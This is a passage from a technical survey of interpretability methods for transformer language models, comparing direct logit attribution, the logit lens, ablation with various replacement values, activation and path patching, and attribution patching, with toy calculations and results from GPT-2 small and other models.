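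*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses the split to find heads that retrieve a fact from a long text. It ranks heads by how much of their contribution to the right answer comes from the passage containing the fact rather than from elsewhere. Ablating the top-ranked heads made the answers much worse. The bottom-ranked heads made equally large contributions from other positions, but ablating them did no more harm than ablating random heads. A ranking by total contribution would have mixed the two groups.

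### A calculation in two dimensions

Suppose the stream has only two dimensions, with $u_{\text{Mary}} = (2, 1)$ and $u_{\text{John}} = (-1, 1)$, so $\delta = (3, 0)$. At the last position, the embedding is $(1, -2)$, head P writes $(6, 0)$ and head Q writes $(0, 3)$. The sum is $r = (7, 1)$. This model uses RMSNorm, so $\sigma$ is the root mean square of the two entries of $r$, $\sqrt{(49 + 1)/2} = 5$. Head P contributes $(6 \times 3 + 0 \times 0)/5 = 3.6$ to the logit difference.

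| Component | Output | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference | Fall in the difference without it, with $\sigma$ recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, −2) | 0.0 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| Head P | (6, 0) | 2.4 | −1.2 | 3.6 | 1.20 |
| Head Q | (0, 3) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.12 |
| Sum | (7, 1) | 3.0 | −1.2 | 4.2 | |

Head Q adds 0.6 to both names, so it disappears from the difference.

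Suppose head P puts 0.8 of its attention on "Mary", which supplies $(8, 1)$, and 0.2 on "John", which supplies $(-2, -4)$. The weighted vectors are $(6.4, 0.8)$ and $(-0.4, -0.8)$, which add up to $(6, 0)$. They contribute 3.84 and −0.24 to the logit difference. The head promotes whichever name it attends to, so its small weight on "John" slightly lowers the logit of "Mary" relative to that of "John".

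### The causal effect that a term equals

The sum is exact, and researchers can check it in a real model. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, confirmed for every case that the heads' terms add up to the term for their whole attention layer.

Each term also equals the direct causal effect of zeroing the corresponding output, with the sign reversed, provided that we freeze the normalisation scale and the later components. If we set head P's output to zero and keep $\sigma$ and all the other outputs at their recorded values, the logit difference falls from $(r \cdot \delta)/\sigma$ to $((r - o_P) \cdot \delta)/\sigma$, a drop of exactly $(o_P \cdot \delta)/\sigma = 3.6$.

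In the real computation, the scale changes when a head is removed. Without head P, the stream is $(1, 1)$ and $\sigma$ falls from 5 to 1. The embedding's contribution then grows from 0.6 to 3, so the logit difference falls by only 1.2. Head Q's direct contribution is zero, but removing it lengthens the stream, which lowers the difference by 0.12. The last column of the table lists these changes.

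The two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem because head P makes up most of the stream, but Baroni and colleagues also found a sizeable gap in GPT-2 small. For every head, on 1,000 stretches of text, they compared the attribution term with the effect of subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing the normalisation. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the recomputed effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). They then fine-tuned a copy of the model while replacing $\sigma$ with a constant, one normalisation step at a time. In that copy, the two measures agreed exactly.

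The 49% figure is for the logit of the correct next token. A change in $\sigma$ rescales the whole logit, including any part that all tokens share. This shared part cancels when we subtract one token's logit from another's, so the error is probably smaller for logit differences, though the toy example shows that it can remain.

A head's measured contribution also depends on the baseline, which does not have to be zero. If head P writes $(4, 0)$ on average across other prompts, then its contribution relative to that average is only 1.2. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by how their terms differ between conditions, but does not assume that these differences add up to the effect of a real intervention, because the final normalisation and the interactions with later components can be nonlinear.

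### Early components and the logit lens

An early head can be essential and still score near zero, like head D in the earlier invented example, because it acts through later components. The vector it writes need not be related to $\delta$, and in a stream with hundreds of dimensions, an unrelated vector is usually almost at right angles to $\delta$.

Oskin measured how far the early layers' outputs are from the form the unembedding needs, using a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. A vector written before the second layer kept only about a tenth of its direction by the final step, while one written in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths. Oskin also tested pairs of components in the middle of the model where one passes something to the other. Describing the first component's output through the unembedding did not reveal the connection, since the correlation with what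 the second component reads was −0.02. Describing both sides in terms of the second component's own layer raised the correlation to 0.28.

Late heads can score zero for the same reason. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* reports late heads in a Gemma model that made no direct contribution to the sign the model output. Ablating them still changed that sign's lead over the alternative, because they act through the MLPs that follow them.

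The logit lens applies the same projection to the running sum instead of to one component. The researcher multiplies the residual stream after some layer by the unembedding and lists the highest-scoring tokens, skipping the remaining layers. Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *LM Transparency Tool*, credit the method to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. Their software offers it at every point in the stream and also projects the output of single components. In one of their examples, the model has to give the last year of a war that began in 1732, and an MLP in layer 10 promotes numbers above 32.

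If we divide by the final $\sigma$ at every stage, a logit lens reading is the sum of the direct contributions so far, and the change between two readings is the direct contribution of the components between them. In the two-dimensional example, with head P before head Q, the readings of the logit difference are 0.6 after the embedding, 4.2 after P and 4.2 after Q. If we instead normalise each stage by its own scale, as a model would if it stopped there, the readings are 1.90, 4.08 and 4.20.

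Like direct attribution, the logit lens therefore misses information that is not yet in the directions the unembedding uses. If its readings show no preference for "Mary" until layer 9, earlier layers may still have done most of the computation needed to find the name.

### Erasure in a four-layer model

Direct attribution also counts everything a head wrote, even if a later head removes it. Elhage and colleagues had speculated that some components clear what earlier ones wrote to the stream, to free up room. Janiak, Rager and colleagues found heads that do this in GELU-4L, a small four-layer model with a 512-dimensional stream (*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, 2023, revised 2024).

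They traced each component's output through the later layers with a projection ratio, which gives the proportion of a vector $b$ that is present in another vector $a$:

$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

The clearest case was head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2). On 300 samples of the model's training text, the ratio between the residual stream and this head's output stayed at about 1 from when the head wrote until the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention block in layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of its output.

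Janiak and colleagues tested whether those six heads would have written the opposing vector regardless of what L0H2 wrote. They subtracted L0H2's output from the values that the layer-2 heads read, but left it in place for every other component. The ratio after layer 2 was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so most of the erasure depends on L0H2's output.

Suppose L0H2 writes a vector that directly adds 2.0 to a logit difference, which causes later heads to subtract 1.8. Attribution correctly gives two large opposing terms. But if L0H2 had written nothing, the later heads would not have subtracted the 1.8 either, so the logit difference would have changed by only 0.2.

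Janiak and colleagues found this pattern when they computed contributions to the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens, at every position in 30 text samples. Because the erasing heads also do other work, the researchers counted only the part of their output that depended on L0H2. The contribution from that part had a correlation of −0.702 with L0H2's contribution, and the fitted line had a slope of −0.613. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's measured direct contribution.

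They also constructed four prompts on which attribution is misleading. They chose tokens whose unembedding vectors line up with L0H2's output, then wrote a prompt for each token that the model completes with it. One prompt was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07. Another was "I went to university at Michigan", where it prefers "State" to "University" by 1.89. The other two led the model to predict "Church" after "Seventh-day Adventist" and a double underscore after the start of a Python method definition.

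L0H2 has a substantial direct logit attribution for all four predictions. Janiak and colleagues then replaced the head's input with its input from 300 unrelated texts, and its contribution stayed the same, so the head apparently favours "bottom" over "top" whatever the text is about. When they did this to the heads with the highest attribution scores on those prompts, the contributions changed drastically.

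By Pearl's definition, L0H2 directly contributes to these predictions, because zeroing its output with the later heads fixed would lower the logit difference. Janiak and colleagues conclude that it does not, but their experiment rules out a different claim, that L0H2 used the words about the cupboard to arrive at "bottom". That claim is the natural interpretation of the score. A contribution that is the same on every prompt acts as a constant bias, and comparing the head's output with its average instead of with zero would remove most of it.

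They recommend averaging over varied prompts with different correct answers, so that accidental alignments cancel, and using activation patching to capture indirect effects. Their evidence comes from one head in one small model, so it shows that erasure can distort attribution but not how often this happens.

Large opposing terms are common in other models, though erasure need not be the cause. Oskin split the predictions of 18 models into terms for single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads. The terms against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net total. The number of components behind a prediction therefore depends on which total we divide by. It is in the dozens if we divide by the net total, but between three thousand and two hundred thousand if we divide by the sum of the absolute values.

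Oskin prefers the smaller count and thinks the opposing terms maintain the residual stream. The arithmetic alone can't show whether this is right, because a few large positive terms will add up to at least a small net total whatever the other terms are doing. An intervention on the GPT-2-sized model gives better support. Oskin kept eight components at the position where the model makes its prediction, zeroed the others there and let the eight recompute. The model still produced the same token. Keeping eight random components instead didn't produce that token on any of 115 predictions.

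### The argument for attribution over patching

Most researchers would take erasure as a reason to follow attribution with an intervention. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, instead argue for using attribution in place of activation patching. In activation patching, a researcher replaces a component's output with its output on a matched prompt. Ferrando and Voita point out that researchers must design the matched prompts, which limits patching to a few templates. Patching also requires a separate run of the model for each component or connection, and its results depend on the matched prompt.

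Their method deals with the main weakness of direct logit attribution, because it follows indirect routes. It starts from the final residual stream and asks which vectors made up most of that sum. It then does the same for each important source, and works back to the input. If $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, the importance of $z_j$ is its share of the total proximity, where

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\left(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\ 0\right)$$

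and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. In the two-dimensional example, $y = (7, 1)$ has a length of 8 by this measure and lies 2 away from head P's $(6, 0)$, so P's proximity is 6. The embedding and head Q are both 9 away, so their proximity is zero and P gets all the importance. The calculation never uses $\delta$. It finds what made up the stream, whether or not that favours "Mary". It also treats the attention weights as constants, so it has the same gap as the older attribution graphs.

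On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the routes were mostly made up of heads that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. They also included some heads outside that circuit that were active on almost every prompt. These heads disappeared from the routes when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for prompts with three different names. Researchers can therefore use the method to find either everything that contributed or only what is specific to the task.

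Ferrando and Voita base their claim that patching is fragile on a task in which a model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. When they used a first year ending in 01 as the contrast, as earlier work had, they found little change in which heads were important, presumably because the model still has to choose a larger number. When the contrast year ended in 00 instead, the heads that handle the comparison became less important. This is a good reason to be careful with contrast prompts, but the same caution applies to their own method when they use it to compare two prompts.

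The claim about speed rests on one comparison. Their method took 5 seconds to find the routes for 50 indirect-object prompts. ACDC, an algorithm that searches for a circuit by patching, took 8 minutes according to its developers, about 100 times as long. The method was fast enough for them to apply it to 1,000 ordinary sentences in Llama 2 7B, where they found heads that attend to the previous token and heads that join fragments of words.

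*The Same But Different* (2024) used the method alongside a form of patching to compare languages. It notes that the method needs no matched prompts but tends to find more generic components and larger circuits. The two methods still supported the same main claims in that study.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares information flow routes with alternatives. Each method ranks the connections in a model. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked connections as a circuit, replaces the rest with their values on a matched prompt and compares the resulting logit difference with the full model's. The table gives the average gap across circuit sizes, where 0 is a perfect match. The last column shows a version of attribution patching, which despite its name approximates an intervention.

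| Task and model | Random ranking | Information flow routes | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Indirect object, Gemma-2 2B | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.14 |

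Mueller, Geiger and colleagues tested the routes, which they describe as non-causal, on 11 combinations of task and model. These did worse than random in three combinations and beat it by 0.03 or less in two more, so the paper's claim that the routes do significantly better than random in most cases is generous.

The benchmark scores circuits by patching, which favours methods based on patching. A method that also lists generic components uses some of the limited number of connections it can include on ones that the matched prompts don't test. But this disadvantage hardly excuses a score worse than random on the indirect-object task, where the routes had looked convincing in GPT-2 small.

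Later comparisons have not strengthened the case for information flow routes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) mentions them as an example of a circuit method but omits them from its results tables. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reuses the benchmark's scores for Llama 3.1, where the routes average 0.59.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) proposes a newer attribution method and checks it against exact patching on all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, again on the indirect-object task. The rank correlation was only 0.39, which the paper attributes to the roughly 900 heads with negligible effects, whose order is mostly noise. The paper also reports that the method misses heads that suppress the right answer.

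Ferrando and Voita were right that exact patching takes a lot of compute, and Mueller, Geiger and colleagues found it intractable as models grow. However, attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, so direct attribution no longer has a hundredfold compute advantage over every method based on interventions. Direct attribution still works on any prompt without a matched second prompt, which makes it useful for choosing which heads to test. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* began with direct attribution but then ablated every head, because a score of zero had already proved misleading.

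## Ablation and patching: replacing a head's output and measuring the change

Direct logit attribution misses any head that works only through later components. Ablation can find such a head, because the researcher alters its output and lets the rest of the model respond. The steps are the same whatever goes in place of the original output:

1. Choose a set of prompts and a metric $m$, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
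2. Run the model on each prompt and record $m$.
3. Choose a component and a replacement for its output.
4. Run the model again on the same prompts. When the computation reaches the component, overwrite its output with the replacement, then let every later layer compute as usual.
5. Average the change in $m$ over the prompts, then repeat for the next component.

Kadem and Zheng trace this kind of sweep to a 2019 study by Michel and colleagues, who zeroed each of BERT's 144 heads in turn and found that most of them mattered little. They also describe a study from the same year by Voita and colleagues, whose ablation results conflicted with the attention weights. Heads that attended strongly to neighbouring tokens were among the least important, while heads for rare words, which had lower average weights, were essential on unusual inputs.

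Most of the methodological argument is about step 3. Later layers have to read something from the residual stream, so "the model without this head" could mean several things.

### Four replacement values

Zero ablation replaces $A(x)$, the head's output on prompt $x$, with a vector of zeros to show how the model performs when the head writes nothing. This also removes any constant part of the output that the head writes on every prompt. The later layers were trained with that part in the residual stream, so removing it can disrupt them even if it carried no information. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues consider zero ablation not entirely principled, because zero has no special meaning inside the network and may be far from a component's usual value.

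Mean ablation replaces $A(x)$ with the head's average output over many prompts. This keeps the constant part of the output, so it tests whether the model depends on the part specific to this prompt. The average usually disturbs later layers less than zeros do, though it may still be a vector that the head never produces. For example, the midpoint between a signal for "Mary" and a signal for "John" does not represent a name. The result also depends on which prompts are averaged. An average over indirect-object sentences still contains information those sentences share, such as that a name comes next, while an average over general text mostly does not.

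Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt, drawn at random, to show what happens when the head behaves as if the text were different. Each replacement is a vector the head produces on a real prompt, but it can be inconsistent with the rest of the residual stream. If this head signals "Alice" while the other heads signal "Mary", later layers receive a combination that may never have occurred in training.

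Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose replacing the output with whichever constant vector harms the model least:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M_a(x),\, M(x))\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's ordinary output, $M_a(x)$ is its output when the head always writes $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two are. The search for $a^*$ starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent. The result shows how well the rest of the model could do with no information from this head. The head may never write $a^*$ itself, but the search favours vectors that disrupt the later layers little.

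An invented example shows how much the choice of replacement can matter. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference in favour of the right name, the rest of the model adds 1, and nothing later compensates. The right name is "Mary" on half the prompts and "John" on the other half. Replacing the head's output with zeros or the mean lowers the difference from 4 to 1 on every prompt, and the model still gets them all right. With random resampling, half the replacements favour the right name and leave the difference at 4, while the rest favour the wrong name and lower it to −2. The average is again 1, but the model gets half the prompts wrong. If every replacement comes from a prompt with the opposite answer, the difference is always −2.

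Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of harm from replacing a head's output. The replacement deletes the head's information about the prompt, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. A spoofed model either processes the prompt as if it were a different one or receives signals so inconsistent that its later activations become incoherent. Only the harm from deletion shows how much the model relied on the head.

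Zeros, the mean, a random resample and $a^*$ all carry no information about the current prompt, so replacing a head's output with any of them removes the same information. The expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constant replacements, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best constant, $a^*$. Any loss beyond that of optimal ablation, which uses $a^*$, must therefore come from spoofing.

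Li and Janson measured that excess for every head and MLP in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They also ran counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The middle column gives the median component's loss from optimal ablation as a share of its loss from each other method.

| Replacement | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this one | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
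|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, then, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation was spoofing. The rank correlation of 0.59 shows that changing the replacement value alone can reorder the components considerably, so there is no single ablation ranking. The last column shows only that two methods designed to limit spoofing tend to agree, because counterfactual ablation is not ground truth.

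Optimal ablation shows no increase in loss for a head that acts as a fixed bias, because the best constant replacement for its output is the vector it always writes. Someone who wants to delete such a head without replacing its output needs the zero-ablation result.

### Patching in two directions

In activation patching, the replacement comes from a prompt that differs from the original in one chosen respect. *PatchLens* (2026) uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves its activations, runs the second for comparison, then runs the second again with one of its activations replaced by the saved one. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the shift.

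Researchers usually call the prompt with the behaviour of interest clean and the other one corrupted. They report how much of the gap between the two the patch closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A recovery of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean result.

The second prompt determines what a patch can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares several second prompts for "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that handle the landmark, while patching from the Italian translation finds those that handle the language. Zeroing a component would disturb both kinds of information. But patching misses anything common to both prompts. For example, if the prompts are about the countries that Angela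 Merkel and Joe Biden lead, patching can't find a component that promotes country names in general, because that component does the same thing on both. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues describe such interventions as high in precision and low in recall, and best suited to two-way contrasts.

A researcher can patch in either direction. Patching a clean value into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching a corrupted value into a clean run, called noising, tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results, as the next table shows for two components, A and B, that feed a third, C.

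| How C works | Clean A into the corrupted run | Corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | Answer stays wrong | Answer breaks |
| C needs only one of A and B | Answer returns | Answer survives |

In the top row, restoring A doesn't change the output because B is still corrupted. *PatchLens* treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information lies elsewhere, but here it lies partly in A. In the bottom row, corrupting A doesn't change the output because B still works. Backup heads, which take over when another head fails, create this second pattern.

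A component that is sufficient to recover the answer may also depend on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and promotes "Prize". If both words are corrupted, restoring only the neuron recovers the answer, because its saved value already reflects the clean words and the clean head. Restoring only the head does not recover it. Noising identifies all the parts: the head, the neuron and both word embeddings.

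### A layer that restores the answer but costs little to remove

In an informal experiment posted on a forum in 2026, patching and ablation gave strikingly different results. The experiment used Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, which has 24 layers of 16 heads each. In the clean prompt, a man has four fruits: a peach, an orange, a grape and a mango. The text then counts off the first three and stops just before naming the fourth, so the answer is "Mango". In the corrupted prompt, "Mango" replaces "Orange" in the count, so the answer is "Orange".

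Patching the clean output of layer 12's attention block into the corrupted run recovered 79.9% of the gap. But when the researcher zeroed all 16 of that layer's heads in the clean run, the model kept 92.6% of its lead for "Mango". Converting the percentages back to logits gives five results to compare.

| Prompt | Output of layer 12 attention | Logit of "Mango" minus logit of "Orange" |
|---|---|---|
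| Clean | Its own | 9.35 |
| Clean | Zeros | 8.66 |
| Corrupted | Its own | −10.72 |
| Corrupted | Zeros | 0.08 |
| Corrupted | From the clean run | 5.32 |

Both findings are right, because the effect of the layer's output depends on the other components. In the clean run, the other components already favour "Mango" by 8.66, and the layer adds only 0.69. In the corrupted run without the layer, they favour neither fruit, and patching in the layer's clean output adds 5.24. That output is therefore sufficient to restore the answer in the corrupted run, but the layer isn't necessary for the answer in the clean run.

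The patch supplies a signal for "Mango", but it also removes the layer's own signal for "Orange", which ablating the clean run can't do. If patching and zeroing covered the same token positions, that removal moves the difference from −10.72 to 0.08. This is 10.80 of the total change of 16.04, or about two thirds. The researcher concluded that every other path in the corrupted run carried the wrong answer, but if so, the difference should have stayed well below zero after the layer was zeroed.

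A fairer test of necessity would put the layer's corrupted output into the clean run, which the experiment did not do. Setting the output to zero is a poor substitute because it removes the signal without reversing it. The experiment also used only one pair of prompts, so it is more useful for illustrating the logic of the two tests than for describing the model.

Within layer 12, patching either head 4 or head 9 alone recovered 17.2%, but patching both recovered 74.8%, more than twice the sum. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so the interaction must arise later in the model. This rules out the researcher's suggestion that one head feeds the other. Patching only one head at a time would have made both look minor.

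### Path patching

An ordinary patch changes what every later component reads. Path patching confines the change to one connection, from a sender $u$ to a receiver $v$. Because the stream is a sum, the researcher can swap the sender's output in the receiver's input alone:

$$x_v' = x_v + (a_u' - a_u)$$

Here $x_v$ is the receiver's ordinary input, $a_u$ is the sender's ordinary output and $a_u'$ is the sender's output on the other prompt. Components between the sender and receiver keep their recorded values. The receiver computes a new output from $x_v'$, and the layers after it run as usual.

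If the receiver is the final step that produces the logits, the result is the sender's direct effect in Pearl's sense. Direct logit attribution measures nearly the same quantity, but it uses a baseline of zero instead of the head's output on another prompt, and it holds the final normalisation fixed.

Path patching can distinguish circuits that look identical under ordinary patching. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two components, A and B, that both affect the output when patched. A might act only through B, or A might write to the output directly while B reads A's signal and boosts or dampens it. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second case.

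In the "Nobel Peace" model, path patching also shows why denoising finds fewer connections than noising. Restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to bring back "Prize", because the head then computes its clean output by itself. To keep the answer while corrupting everything else, however, the researcher must also leave the connection from the head to the neuron clean, since noising would otherwise corrupt it.

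Testing the paths between heads can take many experiments. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, and there are more paths to test if the later head's query, key and value inputs are treated separately. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the whole residual stream at each layer and position, then moving to single components, and testing paths last.

### How the corruption and the metric change the result

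By 2023, researchers were using patching widely but in different ways. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested whether the differences affected results. They compared two ways to corrupt a prompt. One swaps a key word for a similar one, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower". The other adds random Gaussian noise to the word's embedding, with a spread three times that of ordinary embeddings.

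Zhang and Nanda tested an influential claim by Meng and colleagues that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-middle MLP layers. When they used noise, as in the original work, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16. When they swapped words instead, the peak hardly stood out. Across their settings, peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapping words gave the sharper result, so they did not conclude that noise always exaggerates the effect.

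On the indirect-object task, they corrupted the second mention of the subject, either by swapping in another name or by adding noise, then patched one head at a time and averaged the effects over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. With probability as the metric, swapping names detected one of the three name movers that Wang and colleagues had found, and three of the four S-inhibition heads. Adding noise detected none of the name movers and two of the S-inhibition heads, but it also found a head that detects repeated names, which swapping missed.

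Noise probably disrupts some of the mechanism under study. On clean prompts, the name movers gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. With swapped names, they still attended sharply, but to the other name. With noise, they divided their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values brought back the full logit difference after a swap (a recovery of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it does show that adding noise does more than remove one fact from a clean run.

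Li and Janson later tried a different remedy in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with an optimal constant. This concentrated the effect in fewer layers. For groups of five attention layers at the last token, the highest recovery rose from 20.2% with noise to 42.6% with the constant, while average recovery in the middle layers, around 15 to 23, fell from 7.0% to 1.7%.

The result also depends on which names are corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first two names in the sentence instead of the third, almost every version of the method found all three name movers. The two experiments trace different information, because changing the third name alters which of the two names is correct, while changing the first two alters the names themselves. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues go further and argue that the matched prompt largely defines the task. If the corrupted prompt contains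 a random new name, the model has to choose the right name over that one, which is a different task from choosing between two names it was given.

Patching can miss heads that suppress the right answer if the effect is measured in probability. After a swap, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching head 11.10, which suppresses the right name, lowered it by 0.022, just short of the detection threshold of 0.027. Measuring the logit difference, which has no such floor, did detect the head.

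The choice of metric can change where an effect seems to be. In Zhang and Nanda's experiment on factual recall with noise, the last word of the subject had 1.74 times the total effect of the middle words when they measured probability, but 0.77 times when they measured the logit difference.

Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words in the prompt where possible and measuring the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda agree on both. They caution against measuring probability because it doesn't change in proportion to the logit, so adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts. They also note that the logit difference can mislead. A corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model and flattens its predictions will look like a partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately shows whether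 this has happened.

This advice has held up reasonably well, but Zhang and Nanda tested models of at most 6 billion parameters and patched only clean values into corrupted runs. Swapping words also requires a suitable matching prompt for each original, and Li and Janson warn that such a prompt may be difficult or impossible to find for some tasks, especially more general behaviours. Their optimal constant needs no matching prompt, but it requires training for each component and task.

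### Attribution patching

Attribution patching avoids a separate run for every component by estimating all the results at once from the gradient of the metric with respect to each component's output. If $a$ is the output on the original prompt and $a'$ is the output on the other one, then

$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

A single backward pass gives the gradient for every head. For a connection, the researcher multiplies the same change in the sender's output by the gradient with respect to the receiver's input.

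Unlike direct logit attribution, the gradient includes routes through later layers, so it estimates a total effect. But it assumes that the metric keeps changing at its initial rate, which is often false because of softmax. Suppose a later head splits its attention between two positions, and its score for the correct one is 6 higher than for the other. The correct position then has a weight of 0.998. A patch that lowers this difference by 8 cuts the weight to 0.119. But the weight barely changes with the score at the starting point, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.02 instead of 0.88.

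Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between $a$ and $a'$. With five evenly spaced points, the estimate in the example is 0.89. This requires a few more passes through the model.

MIB, the benchmark from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, tests how well such scores pick out a circuit. Write $m(C)$ for the logit difference with everything outside the circuit $C$ patched, $m(N)$ for that of the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ for that of the model with everything patched. Faithfulness is then

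$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The researchers compute $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The average distance between $f$ and 1 across these sizes is the circuit-model distance, where 0 is best. A second score, the average of $f$ itself, is highest for circuits that raise the logit difference the most, even if they leave out heads that lower it.

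The next table gives results from the benchmark's first release, for the tasks on which the team could feasibly run exact patching. The last column is for a model the team trained to contain a known circuit. It gives the chance that a true connection ranks above a false one, so higher is better, and guessing should give 0.5.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit |
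|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| With integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| With integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.81 |

Surprisingly, the gradient methods outperformed exact patching, which they only approximate. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues suggest that exact patching did worse because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. They also note that it tests each connection alone, which may not predict the effect of removing hundreds at once. The gradient methods share that weakness, so it can't explain the gap by itself. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that gradients measure a single head's effect better than patching does.

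Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across all tasks. Scores based on matched prompts also beat those based on means or optimal constants, as expected, since the benchmark itself patches from matched prompts. On GPT-2 small, plain attribution patching had a distance of 0.03 with matched prompts, compared with 0.28 with means and 0.29 with optimal constants.

Keeping or removing whole components gave worse circuits than choosing individual connections, because keeping a component also keeps all its outgoing connections, useful or not. On GPT-2 small, the distance was 0.36 for attribution patching of whole components. This problem doesn't arise when a researcher only wants to know what one head does. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so patching each one exactly takes 144 extra runs per prompt, which is practical. In a model with thousands of heads, a researcher can use attribution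 patching to draw up a shortlist and then patch those heads exactly.

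## Controls that an ablation result needs

If performance falls after a researcher removes a head, they still have to rule out several other explanations before concluding that the head does the task. The code may have removed something else. The head may have topped a noisy ranking by luck, or the model may need it for almost any text. The replacement value may have triggered a computation that the model never performs on ordinary prompts.

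*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) tests the first three explanations on GPT-2 small. The study is a single-author preprint, and the only other model it uses is DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2 with 72 heads. Its figures may not hold for larger models, but the mistakes it demonstrates are easy to make with any transformer.

### Removing one head and nothing else

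In GPT-2 small, each head's result fills 64 of the 768 entries that the attention block multiplies by its output matrix. Zeroing those 64 entries before the multiplication removes exactly one head. After the multiplication, every entry can include contributions from all 12 heads in the layer. Huang audited existing ablation code and found that it zeroed 64 entries of the block's output, after the multiplication.

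A block with two heads and two output channels shows the difference. Head 1 produces 2 and head 2 produces 1. The output matrix computes channel 1 as head 1 plus twice head 2, and channel 2 as three times head 1 minus head 2.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of head 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Contribution of head 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Block output | 4 | 5 |
| Output without head 1 | 2 | −1 |
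| Output after zeroing channel 1 | 0 | 5 |

Zeroing channel 1 deletes part of head 2's contribution and leaves most of head 1's in place, in channel 2.

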